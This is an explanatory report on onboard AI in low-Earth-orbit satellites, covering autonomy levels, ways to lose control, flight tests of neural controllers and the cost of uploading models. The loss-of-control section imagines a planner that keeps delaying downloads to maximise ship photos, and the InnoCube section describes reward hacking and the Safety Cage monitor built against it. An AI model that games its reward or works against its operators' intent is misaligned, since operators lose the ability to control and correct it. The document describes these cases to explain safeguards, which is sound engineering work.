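# AI on Satellites in Low Earth Orbit: Autonomy, Remote Updates and Loss of Control

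## Satellites in low Earth orbit, their software, and four ways to lose control of them

Low Earth orbit is the region up to about 2,000 km above the ground. Most working satellites fly there, including the International Space Station, many imaging satellites and the large fleets that carry internet traffic. Operators control them by radio but increasingly leave some tasks to onboard software, such as choosing what to photograph, turning the spacecraft or firing its thrusters to avoid a collision. Some of that software is AI, meaning models trained on examples, and a few companies have begun to launch computers meant to run AI jobs for customers on the ground. Technicians cannot reach this hardware, so operators have to send corrections by radio or laser, or the satellite has to make them itself.

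The number of satellites has grown quickly. Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics* (2026), compiled by the astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell, lists 17,316 active satellites as of 26 November 2026, about 16,300 of them in low Earth orbit. Starlink, SpaceX's internet service, accounted for 11,177, compared with the 10,020 that Scientific American reported in mid-March. Roughly 2,200 of the active satellites in low Earth orbit cannot manoeuvre.

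### Orbit and radio contact

A satellite in low Earth orbit travels at roughly 7.8 km per second and circles the Earth in about 90 minutes, according to the European Space Agency's *Types of orbits* (2020). Near the top of low Earth orbit, a circuit takes closer to 127 minutes. The satellite's radio needs a clear line of sight to an antenna on the ground, but the satellite flies so low that the curve of the Earth hides it from most of the planet.

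*Why is Space Cybersecurity Unique?*, a 2026 workshop paper by Thummala, Rice and Falco, gives the geometry of contact between a satellite and a ground station. The satellite is above the station's horizon only while the angle between the two, measured at the Earth's centre, is smaller than ψ, where cos ψ = R / (R + h), R is the Earth's radius and h is the satellite's altitude. At 500 km, ψ is about 22 degrees, so even a satellite that flies straight over the station is above the horizon for only about 44 of the 360 degrees of its orbit, or between eleven and twelve minutes. On most orbits it never comes above the station's horizon, because the Earth has turned underneath it. Engineers call each window of contact a pass.

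Operators can fill the gaps in contact with more ground stations or with inter-satellite links, which are radio or laser connections through another spacecraft. ESA runs relay satellites in geostationary orbit, 35,786 km up, where a satellite stays over one spot on Earth. A cheap CubeSat, a small satellite built from 10 cm cubes, may have one ground station and no relay.

Operators send telecommands over the link to tell the satellite what to do, and the satellite sends back telemetry such as its battery voltage, temperatures and the direction it is facing. Operators load many telecommands as a list during a pass, and the satellite releases each one at its set time. The satellite also stores telemetry to send later. *Command & Data Handling, Firmware & Software* (2025), a set of teaching slides from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), advises student teams to store all the telemetry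 they can on board, send down only the high-level readings that show the health of each subsystem, and keep a history of the commands requested.

If something goes wrong just after a pass ends, the operator therefore learns of it about one orbit later. Somebody then has to work out what happened and prepare a command, which usually has to wait for another pass. Thummala and colleagues give the minimum response time as two orbital periods plus the time for analysis. For a satellite with one ground station, the two orbits alone take about three hours, and the wait is longer if the next orbit misses the station. A relay link can shorten it considerably.

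### Two halves of a satellite and two kinds of computer

Engineers divide a satellite into a bus and a payload. The bus supplies power, points the satellite, runs the radio and fires any thrusters. The payload carries out the mission, such as taking infrared pictures. The bus's flight computer receives telecommands and passes orders to everything else. According to *HoneySat* (2025), a paper on decoy satellites for studying attackers, anyone who can send telecommands to the flight software can typically control every subsystem.

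Flight computers tend to be slow and old. *Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the RAD750, the radiation-hardened processor in the main computer of the Perseverance Mars rover, which launched in 2020. It runs at 200 MHz with 256 MB of memory, far less than a cheap phone has. Designers accept this because such chips survive radiation and behave predictably. Commercial chips are faster, cheaper and more efficient, but NASA warns in its survey of small-spacecraft electronics that they tend to be highly susceptible to radiation.

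AI usually needs the speed of a commercial processor, so satellites commonly carry one in the payload and use a proven processor to run the bus. *Towards Employing FPGA and ASIP Acceleration to Enable Onboard AI/ML* (2025) describes a payload in which a space-grade processor controls a commercial AI accelerator, so that the satellite's data survive if the accelerator fails.

How much harm a fault in the payload computer can do depends largely on whether that computer can command the bus. If it only sorts pictures, only pictures are lost, but if it can request a change of pointing, a fault can turn the whole spacecraft, including its solar panels and antenna.

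On a recent flight, Lupu and colleagues used a small Nvidia computer in a CubeSat's payload to find the Moon in thermal images with a neural network and turn the satellite towards it. The computer sent pointing requests to a microcontroller, which passed them to the bus's attitude control board (attitude is the direction a spacecraft faces). In early runs, the team had mistakenly left the control gain at 2. When the Moon appeared 10 pixels left of centre, the software requested a turn of 20 pixels, and the satellite swung back and forth past its target. The swinging came from this wrong constant in the payload software and had little to do with the neural network. The error was enough to move the entire satellite, though it could not have changed the orbit because this CubeSat had no thrusters.

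Designers differ in how strictly they separate a satellite's payload from the computer that controls the spacecraft. OPS-SAT, an ESA CubeSat launched in 2019 as a test bed for risky software, carried a powerful experimental computer and an older, trusted one. According to SpaceDaily's *Polish engineers develop flight software for OPS-SAT mission*, the older computer's only job was to monitor experiments, shut them down if they malfunctioned and regain control. Under the design rules listed in eoPortal's *OPS-SAT (Operations nanoSatellite)*, the satellite should also be safe with no processor running, and the ground should always be able to recover any unit. In the student satellite described in *Development of an Open-Source Spacecraft Bus for the PULSE-A CubeSat* (2025), by contrast, an Ethernet cable lets programs on the flight computer and the payload controller exchange data. This makes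 development easier, but any limit on the commands the payload may send has to be enforced by software rather than wiring.

Sometimes the AI runs inside the bus, so there is no boundary. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, put a small neural network into the attitude control computer of the German satellite InnoCube. The computer is a 40 MHz microcontroller with 256 kB of memory. The team protects the satellite with a separate software module called a Safety Cage, which compares telemetry with fixed limits and switches the network off if a reading falls outside them.

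### How much the software may decide

ESA, national agencies and industry agree on common rules through the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS). ECSS defines onboard autonomy as the ability to manage normal or emergency operations without intervention from the ground for a given period. Its *Space segment operability* (2025) defines four levels of autonomy for running a mission. The examples in the table are invented.

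| Level | What the satellite does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Follows the ground in real time; stores a few commands for safety | An operator switches the camera on during a pass |
| E2 | Runs a list of operations that the ground planned in advance | The camera takes a picture of Lisbon at 10:42 |
| E3 | Reacts to events, using procedures stored on board | A sensor detects smoke and a stored procedure takes a sharper picture |
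| E4 | Works towards goals and changes its own plan | The ground asks for a map of all fires in a region this week; the software picks and reorders the targets |

The scale describes who chooses the action, regardless of how the software works inside. The word "AI" causes confusion here because people apply it to at least three different things.

Fixed rules are the simplest kind of control software. A programmer might write a rule to switch off the payload if battery voltage stays below a limit for several readings in a row, and an engineer can read that rule and predict the result. Planning software takes goals, a description of the spacecraft and a set of constraints, and searches for a sequence of actions that satisfies them. Nobody writes the sequence in advance, so a mistake in the description can produce a plan that meets every constraint but is wrong for the real spacecraft. Learned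 models get their behaviour from training data. Djebko and colleagues note that neural networks typically do well on cases between those they trained on and fail on cases beyond them. The InnoCube team therefore varied the simulated satellite's resistance to turning by 15 per cent either way during training, since no one could know the true figure exactly.

NASA counts planning, search and optimisation as AI alongside neural networks. Wang (2025), in *Space AI*, also lists Starlink's automated collision avoidance as an example of AI-enabled autonomy. This broad usage is acceptable, but it gives little idea of how much freedom the software has. Remote Agent, which flew on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, launched in 1998, took control of the spacecraft through symbolic planning without a neural network, and it belongs near the top of the ECSS scale. InnoCube's network is a learned model, but it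 only turned the satellite to an attitude that people had specified, which is hardly more than E2.

At any level, the operator's control over the software depends on being able to turn it off. ECSS requires that the ground be able to enable and disable each autonomous function individually. In normal operation, a function that the ground has disabled must stay disabled until the ground enables it again. However, each mission adapts the standard to its own needs, so a particular satellite may not have this capability.

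### What separates an orbit from a server room

Much of this would matter less if someone could physically shut a satellite down. Thummala and colleagues identify seven constraints on securing a spacecraft. They concede that each one exists somewhere on Earth, but argue that the combination makes space different. Their argument is about cybersecurity and offers no new measurements, but most of it applies equally to accidents and misbehaving software.

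The most obvious constraint is that nobody can reach a satellite after launch to swap a circuit board or attach a probe, and a failed software update can leave it unable to start. Servicing spacecraft may change this one day. Contact with the ground is also intermittent, so the satellite has to make some decisions on its own. In the paper's example, a satellite has five minutes left before an imaging manoeuvre when a command arrives and fails its cryptographic check. There is no time to ask the ground, so the satellite must follow rules written long before to decide whether to reject the command, accept it within limits, or switch to a safer mode and lose the picture.

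Third, software in orbit moves a real object, and only propellant can undo a change in velocity. A push along the direction of travel slightly alters the length of each orbit, so the satellite drifts from its expected position at about three times the change in velocity. A change of one millimetre per second produces a drift of some 260 metres a day, or nearly 2 km in a week. Thummala and colleagues point out that the ordinary effects of air drag and station-keeping can mask small unauthorised pushes.

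Radiation flips bits in the electronics, and temperature swings between sunlight and shadow wear them down. Subsystems also depend on one another. Pointing the satellite requires power, the solar panels must face the Sun to supply it, and the radio requires both power and correct pointing, so a fault in one subsystem can take down the rest within hours. The least technical constraint is governance. A radiation-hardened processor with formal security certification may cost 100 times as much as a commercial equivalent, and a small firm trying to convince investors often spends the money elsewhere.

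The remaining constraint is that every spacecraft is a one-off, so spacecraft cannot share a standard defence. This holds for science missions and many CubeSats, but it looks weaker in 2026 than the paper suggests, because nearly two-thirds of active satellites now belong to SpaceX's mass-produced Starlink fleet. SpaceX can apply a fix that works on one Starlink satellite to a great many others, but it can also repeat a mistake across them.

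### Four kinds of loss of control

"Loss of control" covers four conditions that have little in common except that the operator no longer decides what the satellite does.

An operator can lose control of a satellite when it stops transmitting. If an imaging satellite passes over its ground station in Norway and sends no signal, its battery may be flat, its transmitter broken or its antenna facing the wrong way, and the operator cannot tell which. The operator can still send commands, without knowing whether the satellite receives them. Any other recovery depends on timers and automatic restarts already on board, which need no instruction.

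A satellite may be active but not respond to commands. For example, a weather satellite might send normal telemetry on every pass while the program that unpacks telecommands is frozen, so the operator's commands have no effect. The remedy is to bypass the frozen program. ECSS defines "essential telecommands", which reach their destination without any onboard software, and "high priority commands", which are electrical pulses that go directly to the hardware.

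An outsider may be commanding the satellite. For example, a thief could copy the command keys from a contractor's laptop and order the satellite to turn its solar panels away from the Sun. The radio and flight computer would be working as designed, and restarting them would achieve little while the thief had the keys. The operator would need new keys and a clean ground network.

A satellite can also act against its operator's intent while the operator can still reach it. For example, a planning program whose goal is to photograph as many ships as possible could keep postponing the turn towards its download station, because each download means fewer ships photographed. The satellite would still acknowledge each message, and none of its parts would be broken. Someone would have to switch the planner off or correct its goal, which is possible only if the designers provided a command for that.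 This worry applies most directly to advanced AI, but the wrong gain in the Moon-tracking software was a mild case of the same problem.

One cause can lead to more than one of these conditions. Thummala and colleagues trace what happens when radiation flips a single bit in a satellite's security settings. If the bit is part of the stored key, the satellite rejects its own operator's commands. If it is part of the flag that requires authentication, the satellite may accept commands from anyone.

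Remedies can also work against each other. Strict authentication keeps outsiders away, but it also locks out the operator if the key is damaged. A command path that bypasses the flight software still works when that software freezes, but it also skips the software's checks. The operator has to choose between such remedies with little evidence. A sudden rise in processor load, for example, may come from malware, a bug or a harmless change of settings.

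## What AI decides on board, and how it has been tested in flight

Onboard AI can affect which data a satellite sends down, what it observes next and where it points. Mistakes tend to be more serious with each decision in that list. Learned models took on these tasks in roughly the same order, and a neural network first controlled a satellite's attitude only in October 2025.

### Sorting data before it reaches the ground

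A satellite's camera can collect far more data than its radio can send during a few short passes, so sorting pictures on board was an early use of machine learning. NASA's Earth Observing-1 (EO-1), launched in November 2000, was one of the first spacecraft to use it, according to a history of such flights by Lupu and colleagues. Its software, the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, used a classifier trained on examples to pick out the observations most likely to interest scientists. IPEX, a CubeSat launched in 2013, sorted images with a classifier that its team trained on four hand-labelled pictures from a high-altitude balloon.

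Phi-Sat-1, a CubeSat launched in September 2020, brought a modern neural network to the same task. The network ran on a low-power Intel chip made for image processing and detected clouds, so that the satellite could send down the useful pictures and hold back the rest. The saving can be large, because clouds block the view of optical satellites as much as two-thirds of the time, according to NASA JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025). (JPL is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California.)

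A cloud filter can do little harm, but its errors are hard to notice. If the network misclassifies snow as cloud, the satellite doesn't send down good pictures of a mountain range, and nobody on the ground can see the error without them. An operator can catch such errors by having the satellite also send a sample of the rejected pictures, though this uses some radio time.

Some developers want operators to be able to ask for results in ordinary language. *SAT-Edge-Agent* (He and Xu, August 2026) describes a system in which a language model receives a request, calls an image detector and reports what the detector found, such as seven aircraft and their positions. The system has not flown. He and Xu tested it on a commercial computer board of the kind a payload might carry, and they state that their results do not show that it is ready for flight.

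They gave the system two fixed jobs, one with a single image and one with two, and ran each job 20 times. All 40 runs finished, taking an average of about 29 seconds for one image and 61 seconds for two. The detector took less than a second on the single image, about 3 per cent of the total, and the surrounding software took the rest. Repeating the same two jobs gives good evidence of whether the parts work together, but very little of how the system would handle unfamiliar images. He and Xu did not measure the detector's accuracy.

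The system releases the detector's findings as structured data before the language model writes its summary. This would matter in orbit because other software can use the findings without relying on the prose. When He and Xu ran a job with the second image missing, the system returned the result for the first image and an error for the second. They did not test whether the system could recover from a stalled program or a restart.

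A model that handles both images and text has already run in orbit on another satellite, YAM-9, but only for two sessions, according to the Ukrainian news report *Супутник уперше сам зрозумів, що бачить із космосу* (24tv.ua).

### Choosing the next observation

Besides sorting pictures, EO-1's software could detect events and plan the spacecraft's response, and He and Xu cite EO-1 as an early case of a spacecraft doing this. Dynamic targeting, which JPL has been developing for more than a decade, does all this in a single pass over the target. The satellite looks ahead along its path, analyses what it sees and then takes a better picture as it passes overhead.

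The first flight tests took place on CogniSAT-6, a briefcase-sized CubeSat launched in March 2024. Open Cosmos built and operates the satellite, and the Irish company Ubotica supplied its AI payload. Ubotica's *One Year of CogniSAT-6* reports that the satellite has run more than 20 of JPL's image-processing programs, including ones that find ships, surface water and unusual heat. These programs only analyse images, and dynamic targeting uses the results to turn the satellite.

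*Flight of Dynamic Targeting on the CogniSAT-6 Spacecraft* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) lists what dynamic targeting needs: a way to look ahead, a fast onboard computer and a main sensor for the follow-up observation. CogniSAT-6 has only one camera, so the whole satellite tilts forward by 40 to 50 degrees to photograph the ground about 500 km ahead. It then has 60 to 90 seconds before it passes over that ground. To save time, the payload reads out only three of the camera's 32 colour bands, and the satellite can start tilting back before the analysis finishes.

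A neural network marks the cloudy pixels in the look-ahead picture. The software averages them along the direction of flight into a single row across the satellite's track, then searches that row for the clearest stretch. Each stretch corresponds to a sideways tilt that the ground team has calculated in advance. The image processing has to finish within six seconds, so SAT-Edge-Agent, which takes 29 seconds per image, would be too slow.

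The software therefore has little freedom. It can choose how far the satellite leans to one side, or cancel the picture if everything is cloudy. The team has already planned the tilt forward, the tilt back and the region to photograph, and a mistake by the software means losing one picture.

The first flight took place in mid-July 2025, and JPL had flown eight by the end of August. The main difficulties came from tilting the camera to look ahead and had little to do with recognising clouds. In the longest look-ahead, the Earth's rotation carries a point on the equator about 42 km sideways before the satellite arrives, so the team built a correction into the tilt angles. The steep viewing angle also meant that the camera's colour bands no longer lined up. The first cloud classifiers compared several bands, so the team built another that needed only one. Most Earth-observing satellites avoid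 both problems because their cameras look straight down.

JPL treats cloud avoidance as proven and has planned tests in which the satellite searches for storms, wildfires and eruptions. Japan's GOSAT-2, which measures greenhouse gases, already routinely uses a form of dynamic targeting to avoid clouds. *Dynamic Targeting of Satellite Observations Using Supplemental Geostationary Satellite Data* (2026) adds images from high-altitude weather satellites to the satellite's own look-ahead data so that the software can account for conditions further ahead. So far, this approach has been tested only in computer experiments on four test problems.

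Scheduling gives the software more autonomy than processing a single picture, because it decides how the satellite uses a stretch of time. In November 2026, Ubotica demonstrated onboard scheduling for watching ships, according to SatNews' *Ubotica Demonstrates Autonomous Onboard Satellite Scheduling for Maritime Surveillance* (2026). NASA JPL has planned a year-long demonstration for 2026 and 2027 in which satellites assign observations to themselves and to each other. One false detection could then waste the time of several satellites.

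### A neural network steers InnoCube

InnoCube's network had a narrower choice than CogniSAT-6's software, since people chose the attitude, but it directly controlled the hardware. InnoCube weighs 4.2 kg and turns using three reaction wheels, which are small motor-driven flywheels at right angles to one another. When a wheel speeds up in one direction, the satellite turns in the other.

Ordinary controllers calculate the push for each wheel from a formula. InnoCube's standard proportional-derivative (PD) controller pushes harder the further the satellite is from its target orientation and brakes harder the faster it is turning. Djebko and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, in which a network acts in a simulation, receives a score for each action and is gradually adjusted to score higher.

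In simulation, the network acted once per second. Its score depended on the attitude error, which the team defined as 1 − cos(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the satellite's attitude and the target. The network earned the highest rewards when this error was below 3.8 × 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to an angle of about 1 degree. It earned a smaller reward for getting closer to the target and lost points for moving away or spinning quickly. The part of the network that drives the wheels first trained for 500 million steps, equivalent to about 16 years of continuous flight.

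The team knew the real satellite would differ from the simulated one, so it varied many conditions besides the satellite's resistance to turning. It measured the sensors' noise by cooling a ground copy of InnoCube's hardware in a vacuum chamber and recording the readings as the copy warmed up. It then made the simulated noise 20 per cent stronger than what it had measured.

The network's 39 inputs cover the attitude error, the rotation rates, the wheel speeds and the Earth's magnetic field, mostly for both the current second and the previous one, along with the network's last command. Two readings are enough to show how the motion is changing. The three outputs are torques (turning forces), one for each wheel. The control loop runs once a second, and the calculation takes only 38 milliseconds, even on InnoCube's slow processor.

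Short passes limited what the team could try. At first the satellite could not run a stored list of commands for the experiment, so operators had to command it live, in passes of 12 minutes at most. The original network also controlled magnetorquers, electromagnets that push against the Earth's magnetic field, and used them to slow the wheels. Slowing the wheels this way would have taken more than 2,000 seconds, so the team flew only the part of the network that drives the wheels.

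On 30 October 2025, during a pass of about nine minutes, the network turned InnoCube to its target attitude. The satellite took 114 seconds to settle, meaning the error on all three axes fell below 1 degree and stayed there for at least 15 seconds. It then held that attitude for more than four and a half minutes.

The real wheels behaved in ways the simulation had left out. A wheel could take up to 20 seconds to respond after being switched on. Wheels sometimes failed to respond to commands at low speed, and the speed readings could jump when the wheel had not changed speed. On 8 December, one wheel failed to respond for several seconds, twice in a row. The network could not hold the target during those gaps, but it settled once the wheel responded, 132 seconds after the start. Because the network had never trained for such faults, its recovery is better evidence that it can cope with them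 than a flawless run would have been.

In December the team ran a retrained version of the network and the ordinary PD controller through the same two lists of turns.

| Test | Neural network | Ordinary controller |
|---|---|---|
| The same turn, seven times | 7 of 7 settled within 1°, in 44 to 96 seconds | 3 of 7, in 66 to 74 seconds |
| Six different turns | 6 of 6, in 52 to 124 seconds | 2 of 6, in 78 and 134 seconds |

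These figures favor the network because the engineers who tuned the ordinary controller were not aiming for 1 degree. The satellite's strictest original task allowed an error of 17 degrees. When the team relaxed the target to 1.8 degrees for the first list and 2 degrees for the second, the ordinary controller settled every time and moved the wheels more smoothly. Djebko and colleagues therefore present the comparison only as context. The flights show that a network trained only in simulation can steer a real satellite, but not that it performs better than a well-tuned ordinary controller.

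The simulation also underestimated how long the seven repeated turns would take, predicting 34 seconds on average when the real satellite needed 66. Thirteen successes in thirteen attempts is a small sample. A controller that failed one time in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all thirteen.

Other groups have followed. AFRL announced in July 2026 that it had controlled a satellite's bus with a neural network, also trained by reinforcement learning and tested in simulation and the laboratory before upload. The caption to the U.S. Air Force's *AI in Space* describes the flight as a shift from AI that manages sensors to AI that controls the spacecraft's orientation. InnoCube had taken that step nine months before the announcement. In August, the companies Shield AI and Sedaro reported a test of an "AI pilot" on a satellite in low Earth orbit, according to SatNews'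 *Shield AI and Sedaro Validate On-Orbit AI Pilot and Edge Autonomy* (2026). InnoCube's result is the easiest of these for outsiders to check, because the team put its telemetry online.

### How InnoCube's Safety Cage works

Before the flights, the InnoCube team examined how a faulty controller could endanger the satellite. The main danger was spinning faster than 20 degrees per second, which would stress the flexible antenna rods, impair radio contact and reduce the power collected by the solar panels. A wheel that loses power while spinning is also a danger, because it passes its momentum to the satellite.

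The Safety Cage guards against these dangers as follows:

1. It caps what any controller can demand of the wheels. During the December tests, two wheels could not exceed 1,500 revolutions per minute (rpm) and the third could not exceed 700 rpm. Torque could not change a wheel's speed by more than 100 rpm each second. The software trims any larger request to the limit.
2. A monitor runs alongside the control loop and reads all the telemetry from the attitude control system. It compares these readings with the limits, including the limit of 20 degrees per second on each axis. Operators can change the limits by telecommand.
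3. If a reading crosses a limit, the attitude control system switches off the active controller and sends no further commands to the wheels or magnetorquers. After a set period it turns the wheels off.
4. The satellite stays idle until an operator resets and reconfigures the system.

The lower cap on the third wheel suits InnoCube's long, thin shape, which makes the satellite turn about four times as easily around its long axis as around the other two. By the team's figures for the wheels and the satellite, speeding a wheel up from rest to 1,500 rpm turns the satellite at about 12 degrees per second around one of the other axes. Around the long axis, 700 rpm turns it at about 24 degrees per second. The caps alone therefore do not quite rule out a dangerous spin, and the monitor has to catch any that they allow.

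Doing nothing is a safe response on InnoCube because solar panels cover all its long sides and collect enough power even while it tumbles. On a satellite that has to keep its panels facing the Sun, switching off the controller could drain the battery, so its Safety Cage would need to hand over to a simpler controller instead.

The team tightened the limits after delivering the first network, which had been trained with no limit on rotation rate. In training, spinning quickly towards a distant target had scored well. On the real satellite, this could push the rotation rate past 20 degrees per second, and the Safety Cage would shut the controller down mid-turn. The network still worked under the caps on wheel speed and torque, even though it had not been trained with them. It passed its first test in October, but the team expected trouble on larger turns.

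The team therefore trained it for another billion steps with a new scoring formula. The formula deducted points for rotation above 10 degrees per second in proportion to the square of the excess, so turning at 20 degrees per second lost 25 times as many points as turning at 12. The 10-degree threshold left a margin before the Safety Cage would act.

Training also penalized abrupt changes of command. Without this penalty, the network might have learned to switch the wheels between strong pushes in opposite directions, which could satisfy the scoring formula without producing the smooth turn the team wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. InnoCube used penalties in training to make the network less likely to choose unwanted actions, and limits in the Safety Cage to stop such actions if the network chose them anyway.

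No experiment triggered the Safety Cage. This is a good sign for the network, but it means the flights did not test the automatic shutdown. The Safety Cage also runs on the same processor as the network it monitors. It can stop a network that gives bad commands, but if the processor itself freezes, the satellite needs a separate hardware timer to restart it.

### Edge Node Lite trains a network in orbit

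InnoCube's network was trained entirely on the ground. Lupu and colleagues, from Caltech and the Aerospace Corporation, trained theirs partly in orbit, on Edge Node Lite, the CubeSat payload they used to track the Moon. The network had already learned general visual features on the ground by imitating a larger model on about 14 million images, so in orbit it only had to learn what the Moon looks like to a thermal camera.

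The satellite sent down pictures of the Moon, and the team chose 40 that covered different phases and included some overexposed shots. People marked the Moon in each one and sent the labels to the satellite. Sending the labels takes much less radio time than sending a complete set of network weights (the numbers a network learns), because the labels came to 172 kB and the weights would be 6.5 MB. On 8 August 2025 the payload trained for about 13 minutes in two sessions.

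The team scored the network by taking the area that its outline shared with the human outline and dividing it by the total area the two covered. A perfect match scores 1, and the network scored above 0.9. That is a good result for 13 minutes of training, but the team kept only eight of the 40 pictures for the final test. The Moon is also an easy target by the standards of Earth observation, where smoke may half hide a wildfire.

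In an earlier test on a ground model of the payload, the computer lost power after about 30 seconds of training. The team had checked the power supply with a continuous calculation that used more power on average than training, but training drew very short spikes of current that the supply could not meet. The team fixed this by running the computer in its 15-watt mode instead of its 20-watt mode.

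Following the Moon took seven attempts. In each control cycle, the network found the Moon in the latest picture, and a Kalman filter combined that measurement with a prediction of the Moon's movement. The software then requested a turn to centre the Moon. The table gives the average distance between the centre of the picture and the target point over the first three minutes of each run.

| Run | Settings | Result | Mean error (pixels) |
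|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 25 November 2025 | First attempt | The code crashed | None recorded |
| 2: 10 December | Second attempt | The Kalman filter diverged | 168 |
| 3: 6 January 2026 | Gain of 2, one picture per second | Swung past the Moon | 200 |
| 4: 9 January | Camera buffer cut from four pictures to one | The aim point ended far outside the picture | 580 |
| 5: 10 January | Gain of 1, two pictures per second, extra smoothing | Still swung | 177 |
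| 6: 26 January | Gain of ½, smoothing off | Steady tracking | 7.4 |
| 7: 30 January | As in run 6 | Steady tracking | 13.5 |

Until run 5, the mistaken control gain of 2 doubled every requested turn. Delay made this worse, because the software was correcting errors using outdated pictures. The camera's four-picture buffer added to the delay. At one picture per second, the software could be using a picture several seconds old.

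A simplified calculation shows why both the gain and the delay mattered. If the satellite completes each turn within one step but bases every request on the picture from one step earlier, the next error equals the current error minus the gain times the previous error. Starting 10 pixels off centre with a gain of 2, the errors are 10, 10, −10, −30, −10, 50, and the swings keep growing. With a gain of 1, they are 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, and the cycle repeats. With a gain of ½, they are 10, 10, 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5, and they die away. Correcting the gain to 1 would therefore not have been enough, which fits what happened in run 5.

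On the real system, run 4 went worse than run 3 even though its pictures were fresher. Before run 6 the team both halved the gain and turned off the smoothing, so nobody can say how much each change helped. The error is also the software's own estimate. In some early runs the filter's output could fall outside the picture, and run 4 ended with an aim point more than 2,300 pixels from the centre of a picture 640 pixels wide. A simple check that the aim point lay inside the picture would have caught this, but not its cause.

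The team could make seven attempts because one that went wrong did no lasting harm. The payload usually stayed on for less than an hour at a time, and its storage drive recorded only about 45 hours of use in a year. The experiments ran in software containers with limited access to the computer's files. The payload reserved two processor cores for the service that carried out commands from the bus, so a busy experiment could not use up the processing power that service needed. The satellite's antennas work in nearly all directions, so it could also communicate with the ground in almost any orientation.

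Edge Node Lite could also recover from damaged software. Its file system held a snapshot of every file as it stood at launch. A separate microcontroller, which also controlled power to the AI computer, could trigger a return to that snapshot by changing the voltage on one pin. A faulty program on the AI computer therefore could not prevent the return simply by failing to send the signal. Restoring the snapshot would undo later changes to those files, and the Moon network would also be lost unless the team kept a copy elsewhere. Checks six and twelve months after launch found no corrupted files, so the team did not need the snapshot to repair radiation damage.

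### Wrong choices that break no limit

People had many chances to intervene in all these tests. InnoCube's unsupervised experiments could last no more than 15 minutes, partly to save power, and Edge Node Lite's team could study each run before trying another. Neither network had to fire a thruster or steer near another satellite. The flights are good evidence that learned models can work on small satellites for minutes at a time, but they give little evidence of how such a model would behave over months, as its sensors age and the people monitoring it turn to other work.

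Longer flights would fill part of that gap, but they would not help a limit checker detect wrong decisions. InnoCube's Safety Cage checks for dangerous motion, and a satellite can turn gently to the wrong place without exceeding any limit on wheel speed, torque or rotation.

This could happen through an error in InnoCube's gyroscopes, which sense rotation. During the tests, the satellite measured its attitude only by adding up their readings. Earlier in the mission, the team had found that the gyroscope on one axis needed a correction of about 0.76 degrees per second. Without that correction, a controller could hold the measured attitude still while the satellite drifted by about 45 degrees every minute. The telemetry would look excellent, and nothing would trigger the Safety Cage. Replacing the network with an ordinary controller would not help, because it would rely on the same faulty readings.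 The satellite would need a second, independent measurement, such as the direction of the Sun or the stars.

A satellite can use a second sensor to check where it is pointing, but its choices of target are harder to check. If dynamic targeting skips a fire because the network misclassified the smoke as cloud, no onboard instrument can reveal the error. Someone on the ground could find it later by comparing the satellite's choices with pictures from other sources. A later check is good enough for cloud avoidance, where a mistake means losing one picture, but it would be too late for a manoeuvre that had put the satellite on a collision course.

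Some people already want onboard AI to do that sort of job. A paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explores AI agents that would handle close approaches between military satellites. It also recommends that policymakers define the boundaries of autonomy in orbit and require rigorous testing. For close approaches, those boundaries would have to cover where the satellite is going and how near it may come to another object, and the checker would need its own estimate of both. Djebko and colleagues want to supplement the Safety Cage with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a controller keeps to stated rules. Such a proof could rule out only the behaviour that the written rules forbid.

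## Sending updates to software and models in orbit

One short command may be enough to correct a single constant in orbit, such as the wrong gain in Edge Node Lite's Moon tracker, but a large model can take two weeks to send. Updates can also introduce new mistakes, and a faulty one contributed to the loss of the Japanese space telescope Hitomi in 2016.

### How much data fits into a pass

A ground station usually cannot use a satellite's whole path above the horizon, because hills and buildings block the lowest part of the sky and signals near the horizon cross more air. Suppose the link works only when the satellite is at least ε degrees above the horizon. The angle between the satellite and the station, measured at the Earth's centre, must then be no larger than

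λ = arccos(R cos ε / (R + h)) − ε

where R is the Earth's radius and h is the satellite's altitude. A satellite that flies straight over the station covers twice this angle, so the longest pass lasts about (2λ / 360°) × T, where T is the time for one orbit.

At 500 km, one orbit takes about 94.6 minutes. If the station can track the satellite from horizon to horizon (ε = 0), λ is 22 degrees and the longest pass lasts about 11.6 minutes. If the minimum elevation is 10 degrees, λ falls to 14.0 degrees and the longest pass to about 7.4 minutes, so more than a third of the contact time is spent in the lowest 10 degrees of sky. Most passes are shorter because the satellite does not pass directly overhead. The Earth's rotation changes pass lengths by a few per cent.

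The time needed to send a file is its size in bits divided by the link's rate. InnoCube's controller network, a file of about 105 kB (840,000 bits), would take about 88 seconds at 9.6 kbit/s, a common rate for a simple CubeSat radio. A 4 GB language model at 1 Mbit/s would take about nine hours of contact, or about 73 of the longest passes above 10 degrees. Hitomi's main control station could communicate with the satellite only five times a day, according to the *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), the accident investigation by Japan's space agency, JAXA. At that pace, 73 passes would take about 15 days.

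Real uplink speeds vary far more than these examples do. *Resource-Aware Parameter-Efficient Model Adaptation for Onboard High-Dimensional Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports measured averages of about 12 Mbit/s up and nearly 100 Mbit/s down for a working satellite in low Earth orbit. NASA's Magnetospheric Multiscale mission, whose four spacecraft follow long orbits that reach far above low Earth orbit, has an uplink of only 2 kbit/s, according to *AI in Space for Scientific Missions* (Ekelund, Vinuesa and colleagues, 2024). Contacts in the mission's first phase lasted between 15 and 80 minutes, enough to send 225 kB to 1.2 MB, so operators would have to split a larger file across several contacts. Uplinks tend to be slower than downlinks because most missions send up little besides commands.

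| File and link | Sending time | Longest passes above 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 105 kB controller at 2 kbit/s | 7 minutes | 1 |
| 105 kB controller at 9.6 kbit/s | 88 seconds | 1 |
| 528 MB image network at 12 Mbit/s | 5.9 minutes | 1 |
| 4 GB language model at 12 Mbit/s | 44 minutes | 7 |
| 4 GB language model at 1 Mbit/s | 8.9 hours | 73 |

These times are for one satellite and leave out packet headers and any data the ground has to resend. The 528 MB network can be sent in one good pass, but an operator with 100 satellites and one antenna would need 100 such passes to update them all.

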